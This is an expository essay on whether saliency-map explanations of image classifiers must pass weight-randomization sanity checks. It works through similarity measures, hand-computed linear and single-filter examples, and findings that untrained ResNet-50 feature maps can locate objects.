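# Untrained networks that compute meaningful functions, and whether explanations must pass randomization tests

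## The randomization test and the claim that every faithful explanation passes it

An image classifier takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a number for each category on a fixed list, such as "corn" or "dog". This number is the category's class score, or logit, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities. In a neural network, layers of simple arithmetic compute the scores from the pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image, and the resulting grid of responses is a feature map. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. An untrained network has the same architecture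 as the trained one, meaning the same layers, order and connections, but all its weights are still at their random starting values.

A large network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a picture received a high score for "corn". An explanation method takes a network and an input and returns an account of what drove the output. For images, this is most often a saliency map, which rates each pixel's importance to the score for one class. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the network's output depends on, whether or not the network performs well. Checking faithfulness is hard because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations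 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The method definitions below follow Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. S(x) is the class score of an image x.

- The gradient map is ∂S/∂x: for each pixel, the rate at which the class score rises or falls when that pixel changes by a tiny amount.
- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value: x · ∂S/∂x.
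- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image b, often plain black, to x, and multiplies by the difference: (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(b).
- Grad-CAM uses the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the last convolutional layer. It weights each one by the average gradient of S with respect to it, adds them, and drops negative values: ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ).
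- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network, but at each ReLU it also sets every negative value to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map.

### How the test works

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had no correct explanations to compare the maps against, so they changed the network and kept the image the same. Because everything a network has learned is in its weights, they argue, a map that stays much the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers did not reflect anything the network had learned. A method passes this randomization test only if its explanation changes substantially.

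For one image and one class, the experimenter computes the trained network's map, replaces weights with random ones, computes the map again, and measures how similar the two maps are. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at a time towards the input, until no trained weights are left. The single-layer version randomizes one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others. The difference affects what a similar map can mean, because every stage of a cascade except the last leaves some trained layers at the input end of the network.

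Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. They randomized it in 17 phases, one block of filters at a time. They also used two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), one with two convolutional layers (99.2 percent test accuracy) and one with none (98.7 percent). Another network, Inception v4, estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with uniformly distributed weights. In a companion test, label shuffling, they trained the network on randomly permuted labels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds the paper's experiments.

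To measure similarity the paper compares maps by eye and with four numbers. Spearman rank correlation puts the pixels of each map in order of their scores and measures how well the two orders agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The paper computes it once with the signs of the scores and once on absolute values, which lump together a pixel that counts strongly for the class and one that counts strongly against it. The structural similarity index, SSIM, works patch by patch. For two patches with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, it is

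(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes inside each cell (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG), and correlates the two records. The paper uses SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, since both suit natural images better than digits on a black ground.

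To calibrate their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure Gaussian noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. But zero is a poor baseline for gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both multiply by the input image, so two maps of the same image share that factor whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper on the same experiments, measured this effect on MNIST. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each of them exactly zero. These shared zeros alone push the unsigned rank correlation close to 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by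 unrelated random vectors correlate at 0.424, so 0.4 is about what we would expect if the network part of the map had changed completely. When they kept the signs, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.

### What passed and what failed

The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed drastically as soon as the output layer was randomized and stayed noisy as the cascade continued. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing very similar maps for the trained and fully random networks. On the bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained and fully random networks were virtually indistinguishable. Integrated gradients and gradient times input failed when judged by eye and by unsigned scores, but given the MNIST reanalysis, that result depends at least as much on the measure as on the methods.

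Adebayo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that methods that fail the test are "inadequate for tasks that are sensitive to either data or model", such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data and explaining what relationship between inputs and outputs the model learned. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray network relies on the growth plates or on a label in the corner gets no help from a picture that the method would also have produced for a network with random weights.

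Later papers have stated the claim more strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the 2018 paper for the view that methods whose output stays the same when the weights are randomized explain nothing about the model. *GeoXplain* (2026), on weather models, cautions that passing the test does not establish scientific validity, but still treats passing as necessary for trustworthy attribution. If passing is necessary, every faithful explanation passes, and a single failure is enough to reject a method.

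Section 5.1 of the 2018 paper contains a qualification that is in tension with this. It grants that "randomly initialized networks correspond to non-trivial representations". It cites earlier work in which networks with random filters did well as a basis for classification, and in which a randomly initialized network, fitted to a single picture and no other data, could remove noise or fill in missing parts. The section adds that an explanation that ignores the weights might therefore still carry useful information about the architectural prior, meaning what a network's structure alone makes it compute. The paper would allow such an explanation only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

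One anonymous reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* thought that section 5.1 should have affected the rest of the paper, and asked for some of the bolder claims to be toned down, for instance by replacing "properties of the model" with "model parameters". The difference matters here because the architecture is also a property of the model. If part of what a trained network does comes from its architecture, then a faithful account of the network has to include that part. Section 5.1 considers what an unchanged map might reveal about the prior, but not whether the same map might also be correct about the trained network. Another reviewer came closer to raising that question, remarking that edges in the map of a one-layer convolutional network might not be a failure of the method.

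### Three requirements under one name

People who run the test ask for different things from it, and the objection bears on them very unequally.

The weakest requirement is that the map change detectably after randomization. A good argument for this is that if two networks' class scores depend on different pixels and a method returns the same map for both, the map is wrong about at least one of them. Binder, Weber and colleagues, who are among the test's main critics, accept this requirement. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), they would use the similarity score only as a binary test of whether randomization affects the explanation at all.

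Whether the test detects a change also depends on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a small image classifier with a built-in explanation map. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after full randomization, which by itself would indicate failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Two smooth maps with no negative values almost always have high cosine similarity, so the score stayed high even though randomization almost completely changed which patches the method ranked as important.

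A stricter requirement is that the new map look unlike the old one. This is what "passing" usually means, and how most readers interpret the pictures in the 2018 paper. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies this requirement to SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the class score back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules. After the last three layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network, were randomized, the new maps had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the old ones. The paper describes the method as fairly insensitive to randomization. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the randomized network still has in common with the original, which similarity scores between maps don't measure.

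The strictest version holds that more change is better, which turns the test into a ranking. *Playing the network backward* (2026) expects a method that reflects the learned parameters to give increasingly dissimilar maps as more layers become random. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and scores the result as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, reading a larger value as dependence on learned parameters. (On that formula a map in which every score has switched sign counts as unchanged.)

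This last requirement has a serious problem unrelated to what untrained networks compute. Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of maps with given patch means and non-negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The formula above makes this plausible, since the covariance σ₁₂ appears only in the numerator of the second factor. Independent noise has zero covariance with anything, so a method that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would get a near-perfect score. A real method can therefore improve its score by being noisy, and gradients in deep ReLU networks do statistically resemble noise.

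Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization ranking with an occlusion test, which hides the features a map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does much worse than those three under randomization. Binder and colleagues admit that occlusion has problems too, because a partly blurred photograph is not a natural input and different ways of hiding a patch give different results. The disagreement therefore doesn't show which ranking is right, but it does show that a large change under randomization is a weak guide to how well a map predicts the effect of hiding pixels in the trained network.

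### The objection, and what it would take to establish it

The stronger challenge to the test concerns maps that stay similar for a good reason. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. A faithful explanation follows the function. Where the class scores of two networks depend on the input in similar ways, faithful explanations of the two are similar.
2. Replacing weights with random ones may leave part of the network's function intact, or part of the function's dependence on the input.
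3. So a faithful explanation may stay similar after randomization, and a method may fail the test without being at fault.

Premise 1 is related to a formal principle that Wang and colleagues list as implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute exactly the same function should receive the same attributions. Randomization rarely leaves the function exactly the same, so the objection requires a version of the principle for functions that are partly alike. There is such a version for methods that satisfy the linearity principle. If the class score is the sum of a part that randomization changes and a part that it does not, the map these methods produce is the sum of a changed map and an unchanged one.

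The looser version of premise 1 can break down for the plain gradient map, because two functions can have nearly the same values everywhere and still have very different gradients. A gradient map could therefore be faithful to the effect of tiny pixel changes and pass the test even where the function had barely changed. "Depends on the input" needs a definite meaning, such as the effect of hiding a patch, before anyone can say whether a map has followed the function. The evidence for premise 1 also has to come from outside the randomization test. It could come from a network so simple that the right explanation follows from its formula, or from a check such as occlusion, run on both the randomized and the trained network. Otherwise the defence is circular, and the same argument could excuse any method that ignores the weights, on the grounds that it reports something that survived randomization.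 Guided backpropagation is the obvious method to suspect of ignoring the weights.

Testing premise 2 requires measuring the network itself, not a saliency map. One can compare class scores before and after randomization, or compare which parts of the image affect them. The scores can change even when the parts that affect them do not. Suppose the new output weights turned every class score into its negative. The classifier would now be wrong about nearly everything, yet each pixel would affect the scores by the same amount as before, in the opposite direction. A faithful map of absolute values would stay the same, while a faithful signed map would have all its signs reversed.

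Premise 2 is fairly easy to believe for partial randomization. Binder and colleagues point to trained lower layers that a cascade has not yet reached, and to skip connections, which add a block's input unchanged to its output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains a weather forecasting model whose skip connections run directly from input to output. It distinguishes an explanation's "sensitivity" to learned parameters, which a randomization test checks, from its "faithfulness" to input-output behaviour, which a deletion test checks. Some of the literature uses the same name for both properties.

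The objection is harder to defend under full randomization. No trained weights remain, so only the architecture can explain anything that survives. Someone raising the objection has to show both that the untrained network computes something structured and that this structure overlaps with what drives the trained network's score for the same image and class. But "same class" means little once the output weights are random. A defender of the test can fairly say that the number in the corn position of an untrained network's output is not a score for corn in any interesting sense.

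*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for comparing trained networks with random ones. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The paper reports that a simple classifier could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success by reading the internal values of BERT, a language model, even when BERT's weights were random. A researcher who examined only the trained model might have attributed all of the classifier's success to training. The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and check whether the trained network's result stands out. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

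That seems right for claims about what a network has learned. A map that looks the same for trained and random weights is no evidence for such a claim, even if it is faithful to both. But the paper uses "dead salmon" for a case where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Whether an untrained network is such a system depends on the question. It has no learned concept of sentiment or corn, but its output still depends on some pixels more than others, and a saliency map is supposed to show which pixels those are.

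The conclusion (line 3) is only a claim about what may happen. One sound example would be enough to refute the claim that every faithful explanation passes, but it wouldn't show that any of the methods that failed in 2018 are faithful. A particular failure can be excused only if the part of the function that survives randomization is large enough to account for the similarity of the maps. For example, if the effects of hiding patches in the randomized network correlate at 0.3 with the effects in the trained network, something else must account for a map similarity of 0.99.

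## Two small models whose correct explanations can be worked out by hand

The objection requires at least one network whose correct explanation can be derived from its formula. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyses two candidates: a weighted sum of pixels, and a single convolutional filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. Neither could classify photographs, but for both, anyone can calculate how the output responds to each pixel, change the weights, repeat the calculation, and see how similar the two maps are, knowing that both are correct.

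### A weighted sum of pixels

The linear model is f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with a separate weight for each pixel. Its gradient is w for every image. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline b, so it gives (x − b) ⊙ w, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With a black baseline (b = 0), this is x ⊙ w.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives half of this, (x − b) ⊙ w/2, because its integrand mistakenly includes an extra factor of α. The printed scores therefore add up to half of f(x) − f(b) instead of the full difference. The error does not affect the paper's argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor how the picture looks once the scores are rescaled.

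Both w and x ⊙ w are reasonable explanations of a linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights a global attribution and the products a local one. The weight wⱼ is the change in output per unit of brightness of pixel j, in any image. The product wⱼxⱼ is what pixel j contributes in this image, so painting the pixel black lowers the output by exactly wⱼxⱼ. This shows, without the randomization test, that x ⊙ w faithfully describes the effect of hiding single pixels.

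Now take an image of eight pixels, four of them black, and replace the weights.

| Pixel | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Old weights | any | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Old map | 0 | 8 | −4 | 5 | −10 |
| New weights | any | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| New map | 0 | 4 | 8 | −10 | −5 |

Both maps are exactly right. With signs kept, the four black pixels have value zero, tie in the middle of each ranking, and have no effect on the Spearman correlation. The four lit pixels have ranks 8, 2, 7, 1 in the old map and 7, 8, 1, 2 in the new one, and the correlation is 0. Without signs, the black pixels tie at the bottom of both rankings, the lit pixels' ranks become 7, 5, 6, 8 and 5, 7, 8, 6, and the correlation is 29/37, or about 0.78. The black pixels produce all of that agreement, since the unsigned correlation among the lit pixels alone is −0.6.

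Integrated gradients would therefore pass the randomization test on this model if the experimenter kept the signs, and would probably fail if the experimenter dropped them, even though both maps are correct. Cosine similarity, which is 0.8 for the unsigned maps, has the same weakness. It was also misleading for the built-in map in *qZACH-ViT*, where the ranks of the patches even became negatively correlated after randomization.

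The shared zeros are correct for both models, but they come from the choice of baseline. With a grey baseline of 2, each black pixel would have received a score of −2wⱼ, which changes with the weights. One reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objected to multiplying by the input for this reason. The reviewer wrote that zero at least means the absence of a stroke on MNIST, but that black deserves no special role compared with grey or white in a photograph.

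Brightness affects the lit pixels too. Over many random draws of the weights, the average size of wⱼxⱼ is proportional to xⱼ, so an unsigned map of a random linear model looks like a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by multiplying each photograph by two unrelated random vectors, and found that the photograph dominated both products. In the published version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they infer that methods of this kind "could conceivably mostly return the input" where gradients are noisy.

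Part of the linear result carries over to ReLU networks that have no bias terms (constants added inside a layer). In such a network, doubling the input doubles every output. The gradient is then the same all along the line from black to x, so integrated gradients again reduces to gradient times input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to compute integrated gradients in a single pass. The independence of gradient and image does not carry over. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, point out that the products of pixel and gradient in such a network add up to the class score, so a trained network that gives a high score must have a gradient correlated with the image. Treating the gradient as a random vector is therefore a poor model of the trained network, though a fair one of the randomized network.

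### The dispute over signs

The sign problem came up before the main paper appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights and networks with learned weights gave similar explanations, judged both by eye and by Spearman correlation averaged over 200 images per data set.

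Sundararajan and Taly replied only about integrated gradients, a method they had introduced with Qiqi Yan in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They were therefore not neutral, but anyone can check their argument. They randomized a convolutional network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, in a cascade and averaged the results over 50 digits. They also showed, without using a network, that shared zeros can strongly raise the unsigned measure. Two random positive vectors of 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, correlate at more than 0.8 when the same half of their entries are zero in both.

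The signed correlation of 0 that Sundararajan and Taly found on the digits would be weak evidence on its own. *Playing the network backward* compares absolute values because sign conventions may differ between the original and randomized maps, which is a reasonable concern. If randomization only flipped the sign of the whole map at random, the signed correlations would average 0 even though the method marked the same pixels every time. But then the unsigned correlation over non-black pixels would be 1, and Sundararajan and Taly found only about what the shared input factor produces by itself. Together, the two results are good evidence that little except that factor survived in these maps.

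*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded to the criticism by adding the signed measure, and got the same result. On Inception v3, the signed curves for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide. Since the plain gradient passes the paper's tests, it is hard to see how integrated gradients could fail on that measure. Only the visual impression remained. In the paper's pictures, the outline of a bird is still visible in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of Inception have been randomized, and the authors warn that visual inspection does not distinguish networks with very different weights.

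Sundararajan and Taly blame how the maps were drawn. When they gave positive and negative scores separate colours, parts of a digit 8 flipped from positive to negative as more layers were randomized. The trained network's map marked whole strokes, while the maps from randomized networks looked disjointed. Rescaling each map to the full brightness range also hides the size of the scores, and the sum of the raw scores moved towards zero as randomization progressed.

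They concede that nobody yet knows how viewers interpret such pictures, and they do not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy. A narrower warning to practitioners therefore still holds. Someone who looks only at an unsigned, rescaled map may be unable to tell a trained network from a random one, because drawing the map this way removes the part of the explanation that changed.

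More recent work on a different kind of network supports the reply. *GNN-VIEW* randomizes all the weights of its weather model at once, with five random seeds, and compares integrated gradients maps by Pearson correlation, because the many near-zero scores would inflate a rank correlation. As a control, it also compares the randomized models with one another. The trained model's maps always correlated less with the randomized models' maps than the randomized models' maps did with one another, and the spatial pattern of the maps had almost no correlation with the input. The results were stable over 50 forecasts picked at random and the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient times input did about as well. Because the five randomized models had no learned weights in common, their greater agreement with one another must come from the architecture and the shared input.

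### Taking the input factor out

If multiplying by the image makes the maps look alike, leaving it out should make them differ more. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They used the usual form of integrated gradients, (x − b) times the averaged gradient, and a reduced form, the averaged gradient alone. For the linear model, the reduced form is w.

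On images, they randomized an Inception network in a cascade from the last layer back, with ten trials per layer. From the third layer on, the reduced maps looked random, while the usual maps still showed the photograph. The SSIM of the reduced maps was almost half that of the usual ones. Spearman correlation fell to nearly zero for both kinds of map as soon as the last layer was randomized, and stayed there.

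So the input factor strongly affects SSIM but barely affects the rank correlation, roughly as the linear example would lead us to expect. The SSIM formula helps explain the difference. Where the image is close to the baseline, both usual maps are close to zero, so the constants C₁ and C₂ dominate the formula and the patch scores near 1 regardless of the weights. The linear model doesn't explain why the reduced maps kept about half of the similarity.

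For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, again with ten trials per layer. The usual form did no worse than the reduced one, and the median cosine similarity with the original explanation was close to zero for both. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per token. They attribute the result to the lack of visible structure in embeddings and to positive and negative scores cancelling in the sum.

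In the linear model with weights w, a token with embedding e gets the score e·w. If the weights are random, that score has a random sign and a typical size that depends only on the length of e. Unless some tokens have much longer embeddings than others, the scores then retain none of the sentence's pattern, whether or not their signs are ignored. The same method can therefore look insensitive to the weights on photographs and sensitive to them on text, for reasons that have little to do with how faithful it is.

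Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, which is the error a map makes in predicting how the output changes when the input is disturbed. This bears more directly on the objection, because it tests whether the randomized network's maps are correct for that network. Over ten images, the infidelity of the usual form was 2.8 for the trained Inception network, 0.06 with a random output layer, about 1,230 when the next block was also randomized, and about 12.7 million when the block below that was randomized too. The team suggests that random weights make the function less smooth, and replacing the ReLUs with a smooth curve sharply reduced the error. Infidelity also grows with the size of the outputs, so part of the increase may only reflect the randomized network's larger scores. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that integrated gradients is as accurate on a deep random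 network as it is on a weighted sum.

Gupta and Arora keep the input factor and remove pixels instead. Their method computes a gradient times input map for every class and keeps a pixel in the chosen class's map only if that class gives it the highest positive score of all the classes, or the lowest negative one. In a linear classifier every class's score for a pixel contains the same factor xⱼ, so for any lit pixel the weights alone determine whether it is kept. With a thousand classes and random weights, the method keeps very few pixels. On the convolutional network VGG-19 the map went almost blank when any one layer was random, so the method passes the test. But the filtered map shows something different from x ⊙ w, namely the pixels that favour this class more than any other. It doesn't correct an error in x ⊙ w, which was already exact for a linear model.

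### One filter, a ReLU and a sum

The convolutional model works on a strip of pixels x₁, x₂, … with a filter of three weights (w₋₁, w₀, w₁). At position i the filter's response is

zᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁.

The output l(x) is the sum of the responses after the ReLU. Write aᵢ = 1 if zᵢ is positive and aᵢ = 0 if it is not. The list of these ones and zeros is the activation pattern. Pixel j enters zⱼ₊₁ with weight w₋₁, zⱼ with weight w₀, and zⱼ₋₁ with weight w₁, and a position that is off adds nothing to the output. The gradient is therefore

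∂l/∂xⱼ = aⱼ₊₁w₋₁ + aⱼw₀ + aⱼ₋₁w₁.

In other words, one lays a copy of the filter over the strip at every position that is on, and adds up the copies. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* derives the same thing for 3 × 3 filters. (Its printed indices fit a filter applied in mirror image.)

In a stretch of constant brightness c, every response is c times the sum of the weights. If that sum is negative, all positions there are off and the gradient is 0. If it is positive, all are on and the gradient equals the sum. Some positions can be on while their neighbours are off only near a change in brightness. The example here is a strip with one step in brightness, with the filter placed only where it fits entirely, at positions 2 to 5.

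| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Responses of (−2, 0, 1) | | −1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | |
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Responses of (−3, 1, 1) | | −1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | |
| Gradient | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Direct calculation confirms that both gradients are correct. Brightening pixel 2 by 0.1 lowers the output of the (−2, 0, 1) network from 2 to 1.8 and that of the (−3, 1, 1) network from 4 to 3.7, as the maps predict. For either filter, the prediction is exact when a single pixel changes by less than 1/3, because no position then switches on or off. Both maps mark only the step. Their Spearman correlation is 0.97 with the signs kept, so the fix that worked for integrated gradients on the linear model doesn't help here.

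These two filters are alike to begin with, since each has its large negative weight on the left. The filter (1, −3, 1) is quite different. Its gradient map on the same strip, (0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0), also marks the step, but its rank correlation with the map for (−2, 0, 1) is only 0.26.

Every filter that responds to the step and whose weights have a negative sum has a negative total gradient on the dark side, D, and a positive one on the bright side, B. The products of pixel and gradient add up to the output, so D + 3B is positive. The gradients add up to the number of active positions times the sum of the weights, so D + B is negative. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives 2B > 0, so B is positive, and D must be negative because D + B is. All such networks therefore give a higher output when the bright side gets brighter or the dark side gets darker, and a faithful map must show this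 for each of them.

Filters with a positive sum can behave very differently. With (1, 1, 1) every position is on, and the network adds up brightness. Its gradient on this strip is (1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1), and the values fall towards the ends only because fewer copies of the filter cover the end pixels. An evenly lit strip gives the same map. On a longer strip the value would be 3 across the step, so the correct map does not show the edge. Other filters fall in between. With (2, 0, −1) on a longer strip, the gradient is 1 in the evenly lit parts and −1, −1, 2, 2 around the step, which is the pattern for (−2, 0, 1) with 1 added to every value.

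If the three weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that a step from 1 to 3 leaves some positions on and others off is slightly more than one in five. In all other cases the map is flat away from the ends. A photograph contains edges of many strengths and directions, and a real layer has many filters, so edges should appear far more often in practice than in this strip, although the formula does not guarantee them. One reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* called the paper's convolution analysis "rather hand wavy" and did not find it clear that edges should appear. That doubt was justified for a single random filter.

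The maps are also correct only for small changes. With the filter (−2, 0, 1), pixel 1 has a gradient of 0, but painting it black creates a new edge, which turns position 2 on and raises the output from 2 to 3. This problem does not arise in the linear model, where x ⊙ w gives the exact effect of hiding a pixel.

### The resemblance to edge detectors

An edge detector is a standard image-processing routine that highlights sharp changes in brightness, using no trained network or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares an edge detector's output with several saliency maps for Inception v3 and finds them strikingly similar. The similarity was greatest for guided backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least under randomization. The researchers also multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which blacks out everything except the edges, and the maps looked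 much the same as before. They suggest that some saliency methods may amount to similar image processing, and warn that a viewer who sees highlighted edges on the right object may mistake them for an explanation of the prediction.

That warning is sound, but the resemblance has two possible causes. The method may trace edges in the picture regardless of the network, or the network's output may depend on edges, in which case a faithful map shows them. A second reviewer found the similarity unsurprising because neural networks process edges and shapes. In the one-filter model with a suitable filter, the dependence on edges can be shown by arithmetic. Without the ReLU, the gradient would equal the sum of the filter's weights at every pixel away from the ends, and no edge would appear. The edge marks therefore come from the architecture, which slides one filter along the whole strip and sets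 its negative responses to zero.

We can't tell from the pictures which cause is at work in Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues write only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked convolutional layers. The one-filter model also can't show that guided backpropagation is sound. The signal that reaches each ReLU from the final sum is +1, so the method's special rule of discarding negative signals never applies, and its map is identical to the gradient. Any fault in that rule can appear only in a network where negative signals occur.

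The two models support different parts of the objection. The weighted sum supports premise 1, that a faithful explanation follows the function, because its correct map can be derived from the formula and changes exactly as the function does. It barely supports premise 2, because under new weights the map keeps only the zeros fixed by the baseline and a tendency for brighter pixels to have larger scores. The high unsigned correlation for this model is a fault of the measure.

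The filter supports premise 2. Replacing all three of its weights can leave the output depending on the same few pixels in the same directions, so the correct map stays similar even with signs kept. Sarpong and Commey write that an attribution that does not change substantially under randomization "is not explaining the model". The gradients for (−2, 0, 1) and (−3, 1, 1) are a counterexample, though a small and hand-picked one. Whether a method passes also depends on the model. The plain gradient is exactly right about small input changes in both models, but it passes on the weighted sum, where new random weights give an unrelated map, and can fail on the filter.

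## An untrained ResNet-50 whose feature maps locate objects

ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional image classifier with about fifty layers, arranged in blocks with a skip connection around each. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, gave this network random weights and used its feature maps to draw boxes around the objects in photographs. The boxes were nearly as accurate as those from a trained ResNet-50. This result makes the random ResNet-50 a much more realistic candidate than a hand-picked filter for an untrained network that computes something meaningful.

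The procedure comes from earlier work on trained networks, where it is called SCDA. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps A₁, A₂, …, each a grid of 7 by 7 positions. SCDA adds them up position by position:

A(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j).

A position counts as object if its total is above the mean of the 49 totals, and as background otherwise. The guess is a box drawn around the object positions. It is correct if the area it shares with a human annotator's box is at least 50 percent of the area the two boxes cover together.

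On ImageNet, the untrained network located the object correctly in 48.2 percent of images and the trained one in 51.9 percent. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 41.8 and 44.8 percent. The untrained figures are averages over three random draws of the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points on both data sets.

Because many photographs show one large object, these percentages should be compared with the score from drawing a box around the entire image. That box is correct whenever the annotator's box fills at least half the image, which happens for 38.8 percent of the ImageNet pictures and 19.1 percent of the bird pictures in CUB-200. The untrained network beats this baseline by 9.4 points on ImageNet and 22.7 on CUB-200, while the trained network beats it by 13.1 and 25.7. The untrained network's gain is therefore about seven tenths of the trained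 network's on ImageNet and nearly nine tenths on CUB-200. Neither network locates birds well compared with one trained on labelled boxes, which reached 96.2 percent.

Similar accuracy also doesn't mean similar maps. Since 51.9% and 48.2% add up to about 100%, the two networks could in principle have succeeded on almost entirely different ImageNet pictures. That is very unlikely because so many objects fill the frame, but a randomization test would measure the correlation between trained and untrained maps of the same photograph, and Cao and Wu don't report that correlation.

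### Why objects stand out

Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to set regions without texture to zero as the network gets deeper. Zeros add nothing to the sum over channels, so these regions end up below the mean. They tested this by changing parts of the untrained network. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes.

| Untrained network | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
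|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| without skip connections | 50.8 | 42.3 |
| without batch normalization | 49.1 | 41.0 |
| with one block per stage | 42.1 | 31.8 |
| with twice as many blocks | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| with softplus instead of ReLU | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| with sigmoid instead of ReLU | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| with arctan instead of ReLU | 36.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG-16 | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| Inception v3 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
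| Vision transformer (ViT-Base) | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 19.1 |

Removing the skip connections does not make the untrained network worse at locating objects. This matters for the objection to the randomization test, because skip connections are an obvious way for a picture to reach the last layer more or less intact. Batch normalization, which recentres and rescales the responses inside the network, is not needed either.

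Depth does improve accuracy. When Cao and Wu removed whole stages from the end of the network, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 48.2 to 47.2, 42.2 and 39.7 percent, then rose slightly to 41.3 with only the first stage left. Removing stages also makes the grid of positions finer, so this comparison changes both depth and grid size. They also varied the number of blocks per stage, which keeps the grid the same, and found the same trend.

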